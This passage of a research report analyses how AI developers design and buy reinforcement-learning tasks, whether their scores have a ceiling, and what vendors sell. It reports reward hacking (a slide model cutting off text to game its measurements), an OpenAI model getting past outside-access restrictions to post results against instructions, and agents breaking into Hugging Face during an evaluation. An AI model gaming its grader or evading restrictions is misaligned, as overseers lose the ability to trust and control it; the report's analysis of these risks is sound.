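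Models wrote the command-line tasks in two ways. In the first, a model drafts ideas from real examples, an agent builds them into tasks, and another agent looks for faulty tests and shortcuts. In the second, a single agent turns a web page into a task and revises it until it passes an automated check. The second method has the same weakness as DeepSeek's trip planner, because one agent writes both the task and its test.

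Z.ai drew its search questions from a network of facts covering more than two million web pages. It discarded any question that a model without tools could answer at least once in eight attempts. Even a question that the model gets right only 10% of the time has a 57% chance of being discarded (1 − 0.9⁸). Z.ai also removed questions that a simple search agent could answer in a few steps. Another agent then checked whether the remaining questions had more than one correct answer. The filters select for questions that need longer searches, but each search still ends with an answer.

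Z.ai's slide specialist shows that exact measurements can fail to capture how good a slide is. The reward combined rules about fonts, colours and spacing with measurements of the finished page and a check for odd gaps. The model learned to cut off text that didn't fit and to manipulate the spacing, which satisfied the measurements without improving the slides. Z.ai changed the rendering software to close these loopholes. The share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92%.

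Writing is the hardest domain to classify. Z.ai scores it partly with reward models, which are trained to rate answers, and doesn't give the scale. If the scale has no upper limit, the objective is open-ended. That would still raise less concern about models acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown than an uncapped business simulation would, because writing a single reply gives the model little to acquire and no reason to keep running.

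### Slow attempts taught the model nothing

GLM-5's context of about 200,000 tokens roughly indicates how much one uninterrupted agent attempt could contain, but it isn't a published limit on training. Z.ai's scheduling also limited attempts. Some computers ran the agents while others updated the model, and the agents periodically received the new weights, even mid-attempt. Z.ai discarded an attempt if the weights it began with were too old by the time it reached the trainer.

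Suppose new weights arrive every half hour and the trainer accepts attempts that started up to four versions ago. An agent that works for three hours finishes six versions behind, so its attempt is discarded even if it solved the task. With these invented numbers, the model could learn almost nothing from work lasting much over two hours. Z.ai doesn't publish the actual threshold. Discarding slow attempts differs from scoring them zero, which would train the model to hurry.

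Z.ai later changed its training method for a successor, GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the new method trains on attempts one at a time instead of waiting for a whole batch, so a slow attempt no longer holds up the others. It also splits long records into condensed segments. These changes make long tasks more practical, whether or not their scores have an upper limit.

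### What Z.ai means by "long-horizon"

In February 2026 Z.ai already used "long-horizon" for both bounded and open-ended tasks. It tested GLM-5's long-horizon ability on Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending-machine business, and on a private set of "chained tasks". Z.ai made the chains by splitting large code changes from real projects into steps that the agent must complete in order. Tests and a judge model determine whether it succeeded. Both tasks are long, but the chains are bounded deliverables and the business is open-ended.

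Z.ai then began to emphasize continuing improvement. On its project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, it writes of GLM-5.1, "The longer it runs, the better the result." It adds that earlier models made quick gains with familiar techniques and then stopped improving, however much time they had. A summary on daily.dev gives three examples from the launch. GLM-5.1 spent more than 600 rounds speeding up a database search and reached 21,500 queries per second, compared with 3,547 in a single session of 50 turns. It also made GPU programs 3.6 times as fast, and it spent eight hours building an imitation of a Linux desktop.

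The database and graphics tasks are open-ended, but they are demonstrations of the finished model, and Z.ai does not say it trained the model on them.

*GLM-5.2*, Z.ai's launch post of June 2026, comes closest to disclosing anything about training. It says in one sentence that Z.ai expanded its training with contexts of one million tokens for coding agents, "covering large-scale implementation, automated research, performance optimization, and complex debugging". Large-scale implementation and debugging normally end with a working product, but research and optimization can continue indefinitely, so this is the strongest published sign from either company that it trained on open-ended work.

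The sentence isn't enough to show that the rewards were open-ended. It lists subjects but not how the work was graded. ByteDance and Tsinghua gave full marks for a 5% speed-up in their kernel project, and Z.ai could have done something similar. One group of tasks in Z.ai's private benchmark for GLM-5 includes performance optimization, and every change has to pass the project's unit tests. "Automated research" could likewise end with a report graded against a rubric, or be scored by how much an experiment improved a model. The sentence also doesn't specify RL. Z.ai might have trained the model to imitate recorded sessions of optimization work, without scoring the model's own attempts.

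Public information about the next model, GLM-5.3, points slightly towards finite tasks. SiliconANGLE reports that before the model received its training challenges, a judge agent verified that they could be solved. A solvable challenge presumably has a state that counts as success. But this is a journalist's paraphrase, and someone might also call an optimization problem solvable if any improvement on the starting point is possible. DeepLearning.AI reports that Z.ai used a larger and more varied set of environments than for GLM-5.2, and lists the training data as undisclosed.

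The following table separates Z.ai's training from its tests and demonstrations.

| Task | Model | Role | Does the score have a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software changes and command-line work | GLM-5 | RL | Yes, all tests pass |
| Performance optimization, automated research | GLM-5.2 | Training, method not specified | Not disclosed |
| Chained code changes | GLM-5 | Benchmark | Yes, the chain is complete |
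| Vending-machine business | GLM-5 | Benchmark | No |
| Faster database search and graphics programs | GLM-5.1 | Demonstration | No fixed target |
| Improving a small model | GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Benchmark | No fixed target |

### Better scores don't reveal the training tasks

GLM-5's result on Vending-Bench 2 does not establish that Z.ai trained it on open-ended objectives. GLM-5 finished with $4,432, nearly twice the $2,377 of its predecessor, GLM-4.7, but it is also much larger and had more pre-training, and either could explain the difference.

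GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 allow a cleaner comparison because, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, they share a base model and "every gain comes from post-training". The score rose from 31.7 to 39.8 on PostTrainBench, where an agent gets one graphics processor and tries to improve small language models by training them further. Something in the new post-training therefore made the model better at a task that rewards continued improvement.

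The gain need not have come from practice at similar tasks. The score on DeepSWE, where every task is bounded, rose more, from 46.2 to 66.9. The two scales aren't comparable, but a general improvement in coding would help with both, since an agent that trains models has to write and debug the training code.

Z.ai also reports that cybersecurity ability "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew. In one test of exploiting software flaws, with a two-hour limit per task, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 105 of 869 tasks and GLM-5.2 on 29. Z.ai knew its own training tasks and still did not predict this, so outsiders are unlikely to be able to infer the tasks from the scores.

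### Can these reports stand in for closed developers?

The open-weight reports are a reasonable guide to the methods closed developers use, but a poor guide to how much they use each one. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai all build tasks from real software projects and grade the work with tests. They also generate search questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The tests for bug fixes follow a format already widely used through SWE-bench. Closed developers also need to grade huge numbers of attempts efficiently, so it would be surprising if they used no such tasks.

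There are also direct connections between open and closed developers' training. Z.ai developed some of its math and science questions with outside annotation companies, which it doesn't name. Such companies can also sell to closed developers. For those subjects, Z.ai also looked for problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could. This method ties the open model's training to what closed models could already do, and it would have excluded any harder problems that closed developers were training on but their released models still failed.

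The open-weight reports may understate how much open-ended work closed developers use, because a company with a larger budget can afford more of it. Open-ended research tasks are especially expensive to train on, since each attempt may involve training another model. If one attempt occupied a graphics processor for ten hours, a group of eight attempts at a single task would use 80 processor-hours, not counting the hardware that runs the agent. Xiaomi acknowledges a clear gap between its own models and the strongest closed ones, and hopes to narrow it by increasing model size and training compute.

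The developers also sell different products. Z.ai sells coding subscriptions for $18 to $168 a month, so it has a commercial reason to concentrate on software. A company that earns its money from office assistants would have reason to train on more spreadsheets, emails and customer records. The share of general tasks differs by a factor of three even between Xiaomi and DeepSeek.

Timing also weakens the comparison, because the public record has the least detail for the months when the mix of tasks was most likely to have changed. The detailed accounts from Xiaomi and Z.ai date from January and February 2026 and describe agent training that consisted almost entirely of tasks that end. In May, Li and colleagues still listed long-horizon and open-ended environments among the directions in which the field was developing. Z.ai referred to research and optimization in June but gave no task counts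 or graders.

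## The market for bought environments

Closed developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google buy some of their training tasks from other companies. Both buyers and sellers have talked about these purchases, and their accounts give some evidence about training that the developers don't list in public.

The most careful account of this market is by Barber and Denain, published by early February 2026. Eighteen people contributed, nine on calls and nine by text or email. They worked at environment vendors, large AI laboratories, and newer, smaller laboratories. Four others only checked the findings. The contributors are anonymous, and Barber and Denain don't report how many worked for buyers and how many for sellers. Many of the findings each come from one or two people, so the study is better evidence of how the market works than of how common any practice is.

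### From labelling data to building offices

Before this market existed, developers paid outside firms to hire people to write and rate training examples. Scale AI was one of the largest of these firms. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts its 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion. After Meta bought a large stake in Scale in 2025, several other developers mostly stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see which data they wanted most. An order for training tasks also shows what a developer is trying to teach its models, which helps explain why this market is secretive.

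Meanwhile, Scale's competitors were moving into environments. Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* that by September 2025 Surge had set up a unit to build them and Mercor was developing them for coding, health care and law. Turing and Handshake, two other suppliers of human-written data, also entered the market. These firms' main advantage is staff. One founder told Barber and Denain that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than a developer can hire people for it.

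Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 specialist start-ups selling training environments by January 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some copy websites such as DoorDash so that agents can practise ordering food. Mechanize concentrates on software engineering, and Halluminate on finance. Plato, which builds simulated jobs for agents, raised $16 million in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

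Companies that supply expert-written tasks have started to merge with companies that build the software environments. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds practice versions of programs such as Excel, Salesforce and Slack. The deal pairs Mercor's experts, who write the tasks and rubrics, with Deeptune's software, in which agents carry out the tasks (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). Deeptune had raised $43 million a few months earlier.

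Prime Intellect opened a public hub of environments for smaller developers, and it also sells them computing power. It pays bounties for new environments. Some involve textbook questions, and one involves training a small language model as fast as possible. Outsiders can inspect open environments and their graders, but not environments sold under exclusive contracts. However, an environment's presence on the hub is no evidence that a large developer trained on it.

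Developers also compete with their suppliers. Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* that all the big laboratories build their own environments but also use vendors because the work is so complex. Her firm led Deeptune's funding round, so it stood to gain from demand for vendors. A founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing".

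### Rapid growth, measured loosely

Mercor's valuation doubled from $10 billion in October 2025 to $20 billion in November 2026, when the company raised $750 million (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed annualized revenue of $3 billion (NDTV, *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, 2026). The specialists are much smaller, but some are growing quickly. The Information reported in 2026 that the annualized revenue of Fleet, which sells copies of popular applications, had grown from $1 million to more than $60 million within months. Halluminate's chief executive claimed that the company was profitable and that four of the top five closed American laboratories were customers (Shao, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, 2026).

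| Vendor | Revenue | Who gave the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion annualized, November 2026 | Chief executive | NDTV |
| Surge | $1.2 billion in 2024 | The company | Çelebi |
| Fleet | Over $60 million annualized, 2026 | One unnamed person | The Information |
| Halluminate | Mid-eight figures annualized, October 2026 | Chief executive | Shao |

Annualized revenue is a projection. Mercor's $3 billion is its latest month's sales, $250 million, multiplied by twelve. Fleet's figure is its latest quarter's revenue, about $15 million, multiplied by four. One large order could inflate either figure.

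Mercor's total also covers much more than environments, including evaluations and data written by experts. Foody calls it gross revenue, so it probably includes money that Mercor passes on to those experts. A growing share also comes from customers other than the large laboratories. Foody (2026), *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced the November round, describes taking the methods Mercor built for those laboratories to ordinary businesses that want to train their own models. Nvidia also paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in one quarter for expert data for its open Nemotron models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*, which relays reporting by The Information.

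Scale AI has published the closest thing to a figure for RL's share. It says that nearly half of its new data-training projects involve RL environments, a statement that Shao dates to February 2026. That month Chetan Rane, who runs Scale's products for agents and RL environments, told Kantrowitz (2026) that more than half of Scale's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

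Both can be true, because RL doesn't always need an environment. For a math problem, it needs only a known answer. Kantrowitz's headline goes further than Rane's figure supports, because Scale sees only the work that customers send it and had recently lost several large customers. A developer could also double its orders for environments while still using most of its computing power to train models to predict text.

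### What developers ask for

Code and math tasks came first, and Barber and Denain's interviewees still described them as the most plentiful. One interviewee thought math might be shrinking. A founder said that math tasks are easy to produce but that training on them improves other skills less. Coding remained a major source of demand, and office work, such as filing an expense report, making a pivot table or updating a customer's record, was growing fast. Interviewees expected most of the near-term growth to come from coding and office work.

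*RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), an essay by the investment firm Wing VC, suggests that the markets for coding and computer-use environments grew first because the work is valuable, leaves a machine-readable record, and has outcomes that a program can check with little ambiguity. For example, a program can check whether a customer database contains the new address.

Buyers also now want more realistic work. One founder had seen coding tasks move beyond a bug report with hidden tests towards a workplace with a code editor, GitHub and the project tracker Linear. Kourabi and Patel describe environments that send the agent a Slack message halfway through the job, asking for a change to the feature it is building. The agent must then revise its plan, but the job still ends when the revised feature works.

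Interest in longer tasks was growing in both coding and office work. The founder who called them the future direction gave the example of an agent that works through several browser tabs, then submits something. Halluminate's finance benchmark includes a more demanding task, in which an agent has to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal keep changing. The best of the seven models tested averaged 51% across the benchmark's 88 tasks. Halluminate uses such failures to decide which training environments to build.

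Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful, a roughly three- to fourfold increase each year. By complexity he means longer attempts, harder reasoning or more files. A developer could keep buying tasks that are more complex in these ways even if every one of them had a maximum score.

### Why buyers' quality checks favour tasks with an end

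Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as essential more consistently than any other quality. For example, a model might look up a published solution, and a grader that checks only the result would give it full marks. One founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. Buyers still worried about reward hacking even though models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year.

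They also wanted tasks of the right difficulty. Several interviewees asked for a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

Because of these requirements, hard tasks take many attempts to test. A task that the model solves 2% of the time has about a 27% chance of no successes in 64 attempts. In a group of eight attempts, that chance is 85%, and the model would learn nothing from a group with no successes.

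A success rate only makes sense for tasks that an attempt can pass or fail. If a buyer tests an expense-report task and the grader passes two of 64 attempts, a reviewer can open those two reports and check whether the agent filed the right amounts. If the task is instead to run a simulated shop, and the 64 attempts earn between $900 and $4,000, there are no passes to inspect. To trust the scores, the reviewer would have to work out whether each agent earned its money in the intended way. The buyer could set a pass mark of $3,000, but that would turn the task into a bounded one.

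Mistakes in the grader can also do more damage when the score has no ceiling. If a bug in the shop lets an agent collect refunds for goods it never bought, each false refund raises the score, and the highest-scoring attempts will be those that exploit the bug most. A similar bug in the expense-report task could earn the agent full marks but no more, though training would still reinforce the cheating.

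Buyers' stated criteria suggest that vendors can more easily sell tasks with a defined finish. This is an inference, because Barber and Denain don't sort tasks by whether their scores have a ceiling. Scale's description of its own product fits the inference. It says its tasks have "concrete goals and starting conditions" and its graders check for measurable changes in the simulated system.

The pressure toward bounded tasks is weaker where a score without a fixed target is easy to measure reliably. For example, Prime Intellect offered a bounty for faster training of a small language model, which can be graded mostly by timing the training and testing the finished model. Buyers are also dissatisfied with simple pass marks in coding. One researcher pointed out that many solutions can pass the tests while some are much better engineered. A grader that rewards better engineering has to compare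 solutions or judge them against a rubric. A rubric with a top mark keeps the task bounded, but some vendors sell tasks without such a limit.

### Prices

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to several of Barber and Denain's interviewees. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. Environments cost more, since one environment can support many tasks. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee had heard of a price of around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Two founders separately said that exclusive use costs four to five times as much. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter.

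Buying DeepSeek's 85,267 agent tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $17 million and $171 million. That may be part of the reason DeepSeek had models and software build so many of them.

The most explicit argument for paying high prices comes from a seller. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, an article published by Mechanize, estimated how much computing power a developer uses on each task:

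- 500,000 tokens per attempt × 64 attempts = 32 million tokens
- 32 million tokens × $15 per million = $480 for one training run
- $480 × 5 training runs = $2,400 over the life of the task

According to the article, a developer that will spend $2,400 training a model on a task has little reason to save money by buying a bad task for $100. The general point is reasonable, because a faulty grader wastes every attempt and may teach the model to cheat, but the $2,400 figure is much less certain.

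The 500,000-token figure is a forecast. In August 2025 Mechanize was seeing about 100,000 tokens per attempt on the most advanced tasks, and assumed this would grow fivefold in a year. At 100,000 tokens, the cost falls to $96 per run and $480 over five runs, close to the roughly $500 the article gives as the sensible minimum price at the time. Barber and Denain cite the $2,400 as an estimate of what developers spend, without mentioning that it was a projection.

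The $15 is what xAI charged customers for a million output tokens from its model Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues use this price because a developer could have sold the same computing power to customers. It is a fair measure if customers would have bought all of that computing power, but the direct cost of running the chips could be much lower. The calculation also leaves out the cost of updating the weights.

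The group of 64 attempts came from an earlier DeepSeek model. Nvidia used 16 attempts for code repair in Nemotron-Cascade 2. With 16 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, Mechanize's method gives $24 per run and $120 over five runs, a twentieth of its headline figure. The calculation is still useful for showing what raises the cost, which doubles if either the length or the number of attempts doubles.

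Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from tasks that software generates cheaply. Half a year later, typical prices reported in the interviews were lower. Contrary to the prediction, DeepSeek used agents to build tasks. Closed developers may have chosen differently, but the economics evidently don't force every developer towards expensive handmade tasks. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, had a commercial interest in arguing otherwise.

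### SemiAnalysis on who buys what

Kourabi and Patel give the most detailed account of how individual developers buy environments. They present some of it as fact and some as their own belief, and they name no sources for any claim in this table.

| Developer | Stated as fact | Marked as "we believe" or "we think" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Often the first customer of new vendors, under exclusive contracts; coding is central, computer use a priority, biology growing | Works with more than a dozen environment vendors; makes them follow set technical frameworks in most domains |
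| OpenAI | Bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent; is building its own team for human data | Uses fewer vendors than Anthropic but spends more on data overall |
| Google | Individual research teams buy separately, mainly coding and computer-use environments, particularly ones related to machine learning | Uses little computing power for post-training compared with the other laboratories |

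They also suggest a motive for Anthropic's long list of vendors. Competition between the vendors would push prices down, and the vendors' investors would in effect subsidize the environments. OpenAI's in-house team would save money by cutting out vendors' margins. These explanations are plausible, but neither company has confirmed them in the article.

None of these claims includes details of how buyers scored the tasks. "Computer use" could mean booking a table, which has an end, or increasing an online shop's sales, which may not. The interest Google's teams showed in machine-learning environments hints at open-ended work, because models can always get a little better, but repairing a broken training program is as bounded as any other bug fix.

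Kourabi and Patel also believe that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups for their private code. This has some support, because public code yields few usable tasks and private code offers a new source. They describe SWE-rebench, a research project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from public projects and kept only 21,336 tasks, or about 5%, after filters and tests much like DeepSeek's. A developer can also make more tasks from each project by deliberately introducing bugs, and Kourabi and Patel think the leading laboratories do something close to a combination of both methods.

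They think that Surge also sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and they believe that such environments did much to improve Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. If they are right about Surge, the market connects closed developers with some of the companies in the previous section, and the open-weight reports would be somewhat better guides to the kinds of task that closed developers buy. The reports would not be better guides to the proportions of each kind, since two customers of one vendor can order quite different things.

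### Did Anthropic spend a billion dollars?

The best-known spending figure comes from a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Other publications soon described the spending as more definite. Çelebi called it a reported plan to allocate the money, and IEEE Spectrum wrote of laboratories "investing billions" in environments. The discussion alone doesn't show that Anthropic spent the money, and the wording that Barber and Denain relay doesn't establish that all of it would have gone to vendors. Some could have paid for Anthropic's own staff.

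Wing's January 2026 estimate is much lower. Wing put Anthropic's annual spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments in the tens of millions of dollars and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Starting from $30 million, spending would reach $90–150 million. Even starting from $90 million and growing fivefold, it would reach $450 million, less than half the amount discussed.

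Wing has a stake in this market. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reports that Wing led a funding round for Bespoke Labs, announced in July 2026. Investors benefit when a market looks large, so self-interest could explain Wing's optimistic growth forecast, but not why its estimate is so far below the billion. Some of the buyers' employees also have stakes in vendors. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested in Halluminate, according to Wu, and Bespoke Labs has backers at the same three companies.

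Vendors' revenue provides a rough check on spending. At their latest rates, Fleet and Halluminate together claim about $110 million a year from all their customers. With dozens of other vendors, developers' combined spending on environments in 2026 could easily have reached several hundred million dollars, which would be consistent with Wing's forecast. Anthropic alone could still have spent a billion, because Surge and Mercor are much larger and don't separate environments from their other sales, but none of these figures shows that it did.

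Even a billion dollars would have been small compared with the cost of computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The two figures are for companies of different sizes, but the comparison suggests that developers could afford many more environments if they could find good ones. The interviewees mostly described the shortage as one of management and quality control. One lab researcher complained that vendors produce many useless, buggy copies of websites.

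### Why purchases don't reveal the training mix

Even a complete set of vendor invoices wouldn't show what each purchase was for. A developer can use an environment for RL, for testing a finished model, or for producing successful attempts that another model learns to imitate. One vendor's employee said that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. But when Barber and Denain asked a founder how customers divided their use between RL and producing examples, the founder said this "would be pretty hard to answer". Another founder thought that developers behind the leaders use environments more for imitation, because RL at large scale is harder to set up.

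Prices also distort spending as a measure of what agents were trained on. If a developer buys 1,000 exclusive coding tasks at $2,000 each and 5,000 spreadsheet tasks at $300 each, coding accounts for 57% of the money but 17% of the tasks. If the developer instead bought the same coding tasks without exclusivity, at a quarter of the price, coding would account for only 25% of the money, even though the training could be identical.

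Kourabi and Patel say that developers buy website copies once and reuse them for later models. They say developers also feed records of old attempts into mid-training, a stage in which a model continues learning to predict text from selected material. An environment bought in 2025 can therefore influence a model released in late 2026 without appearing in 2026 spending.

The largest gap in the evidence from this market is the work that developers do in-house. Barber and Denain write that developers do this to avoid vendors' margins, to keep their training priorities confidential, and because they have their own expertise in some domains, such as AI research. An AI laboratory has little need for outside experts in that field, and it already has the code, the hardware and records of past experiments.

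This matters because AI research lends itself to scores that can keep improving, such as a model's training speed or accuracy. If developers do train on open-ended objectives, some of the most likely examples would be tasks that never reach the market. Google's teams reportedly looked for machine-learning environments from vendors, and Prime Intellect has offered bounties for AI research tasks, so the separation isn't complete. Still, AI research probably makes up a smaller share of the tasks a developer buys than of all the tasks it trains on.

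Vendors sometimes learn more about a customer's methods than the founder's remark suggests. In March 2026 hackers stole an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor, including internal records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its RL pipelines. Lazarus doesn't describe those records further, so her report isn't evidence of the mix of tasks. Foody told her that every frontier lab had expanded its business with Mercor since the breach, but Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of it. Either way, the theft gave developers another reason not to share their most sensitive tasks with vendors.

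## OpenAI: from math and code to agents that work for hours

OpenAI usually describes its RL tasks in a sentence or two of a launch post or a system card, the document on a model's abilities and risks that it publishes at release. The descriptions below give the kinds of work but not the number of tasks, and only one, about a web-research agent, explains how OpenAI graded them. In 2026 OpenAI also published several posts about safety problems and pauses in its training, which include a few incidental details about the tasks.

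### A sentence or two per product

In its 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI says it trained the model "with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought", meaning the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This describes the skill but not the tasks used to train it. Barber and Denain give a more specific account, in which o1 learned from math and coding problems with checkable answers.

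OpenAI disclosed much more about deep research, an agent launched in February 2025 that searches the web and writes reports. According to its system card, the training tasks ranged from questions with known answers to "more open-ended tasks with accompanying rubrics for grading". A reasoning model graded each response against the answer or the rubric. OpenAI evidently uses "open-ended" to mean that many different reports could be good. These tasks were probably still bounded, because a rubric normally has a maximum score, but OpenAI doesn't publish the scale.

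Codex, a coding agent, followed in May 2025. OpenAI said it had used RL on real-world coding tasks in a variety of environments to teach the model to write code in the style people prefer and to keep running tests until they passed. For GPT-5-Codex, that September, OpenAI listed tasks such as building whole projects, adding features, debugging, large reorganizations of code and code review. Each of these normally ends with a deliverable. Tests are an obvious way to grade most of them, but they can't measure style or the quality of a review, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it scored those.

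ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, combined deep research with Operator, an earlier agent that clicks and types on websites. OpenAI again described skills when it credited RL with teaching Operator to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events. Kourabi and Patel, who are outside the company, made the most concrete claim about ChatGPT agent's practice material, reporting that OpenAI bought hundreds of copies of websites to develop it.

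GPT-5's system card describes RL in about as general terms as o1's, saying that the models learned to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that the model underlying GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had been trained on agent tasks in software engineering, math, research and other fields. "Research" could mean running experiments to improve a model or looking things up, as deep research does.

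OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips in its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Astra's system card, OpenAI attributes some of the model's better behaviour to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't say in that passage what it graded.

The table applies the three properties to these statements. The entries marked "probably" or "presumably" are inferences.

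| Product | Tasks OpenAI names | Grader | Ceiling | Working time OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Reasoning | Not stated; presumably known answers and tests | Probably | None |
| Deep research | Web questions and reports | A model, using answers or rubrics | Yes for answers, probably for reports | 5–30 minutes |
| Codex | Real-world coding | Presumably tests, plus some measure of style | Probably | 1–30 minutes |
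| GPT-5-Codex | Projects, features, debugging, code review | Not stated | Probably | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Software, math, research | Not stated | Unknown for research | More than 24 hours |

The last column shows how long the finished models worked when people used or tested them. OpenAI doesn't say how long the training attempts lasted. It trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to condense its earlier work when it runs out of context and then continue, so at least some training attempts presumably went past the context limit. But a model that has learned to do this a few times in a row could keep doing it for a day, even if no training attempt lasted nearly that long.

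### A model trained for long-running tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) discusses an internal model that the company trained for long-running tasks and designed to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

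OpenAI writes that such models can solve "difficult, open-ended problems". As with deep research, we can't tell from that phrase whether a score had a ceiling. Nobody knew beforehand whether the conjecture was true, but a grader that rewarded only a valid disproof would make the task bounded, because one disproof would complete it. If the grader rewarded ever larger numbers of unit distances, the objective could be open-ended. OpenAI doesn't say that it trained the model on either objective.

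According to the post, OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long attempts. It trained the new model to remember them, and says the model then stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it used RL for this, but it would be easy to build a suitable RL task that is bounded even though each attempt is long. For example, a developer could tell the agent at the start not to change a certain file, give it several hours of other work, and check the file at the end.

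The post also includes a clearly open-ended task, the NanoGPT speedrun, but OpenAI presents it as an internal evaluation. In this public contest, participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, with no set count at which the work is finished. OpenAI's model found a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the small model's weights. Later record-setters who cited its work reduced the count from 3,030 steps to 2,890.

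OpenAI therefore had a working open-ended research task with an objective score that was easy to compute, and could have trained on it with little extra engineering. But it had a reason not to, because training on a test makes the test less informative. The contest is also less suitable for training if agents can read each other's solutions, because a good score may then come from copying, and the record they have to beat keeps changing. One of the later records came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had read the OpenAI model's public entry and built on it.

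The speedrun also produced one of the safety failures that led OpenAI to pause internal access to the model. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which call for a submission on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up on the submission when they met the same restrictions.

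This persistence doesn't show that the model was trained on goals that are never finished. Publishing an entry is a finite task, done once the entry is up. A model could also learn persistence from bounded tasks alone. If an agent has a 5% chance of fixing a bug in the next hour and gets zero for giving up, training will favour agents that use the hour, unless the grader deducts points for time or penalizes the methods they use. Hard tasks with all-or-nothing scores, which DeepSeek and Xiaomi used in large numbers, create the same incentive. The maximum score gives the agent a point at which to stop after it succeeds, but doesn't affect what it does before then.

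### What OpenAI paused

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then tightened security for both testing and training, and paused several kinds of work while it did so. A second incident, in September, happened during training.

| What OpenAI stopped in 2026 | When it restarted |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could access the internet | Case by case, from shortly after the July incident |
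| RL on its latest models intended for deployment | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned frontier RL run | August 28 |
| Frontier training, after the incident of September 20 | October 1 |

The second and third rows correspond to what press reports called "deployment-focused" RL and the largest frontier run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, says that the two-week pause covered the company's latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, adds that the pause included some of Astra's training, and that the larger runs held back for longer were for future versions of Astra.

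So the two runs seem to differ mainly in size and timing. OpenAI presumably intends to release future versions of Astra as well, which would make the largest run "deployment-focused" in the ordinary sense. OpenAI names no tasks for either run, and neither post indicates that the first label refers to office work for customers or the second to open-ended research.

The August post does show how routine tool use had become. OpenAI says it had already concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and internal use of frontier models, because these can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and internal or external networks. Since the July incident, it has required monitoring for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, in all RL and evaluations that involve tools. A rule for RL "involving tools" suggests that some RL still doesn't use them,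 since a model can solve a math problem, for example, without tools. OpenAI doesn't say what share of its RL involves tools.

The tools an agent needs don't show whether its task has an end. An agent needs to execute code both to fix a bug and to keep making a program faster. The first row of the table would cover both tasks.

### Learning to browse a copy of the web

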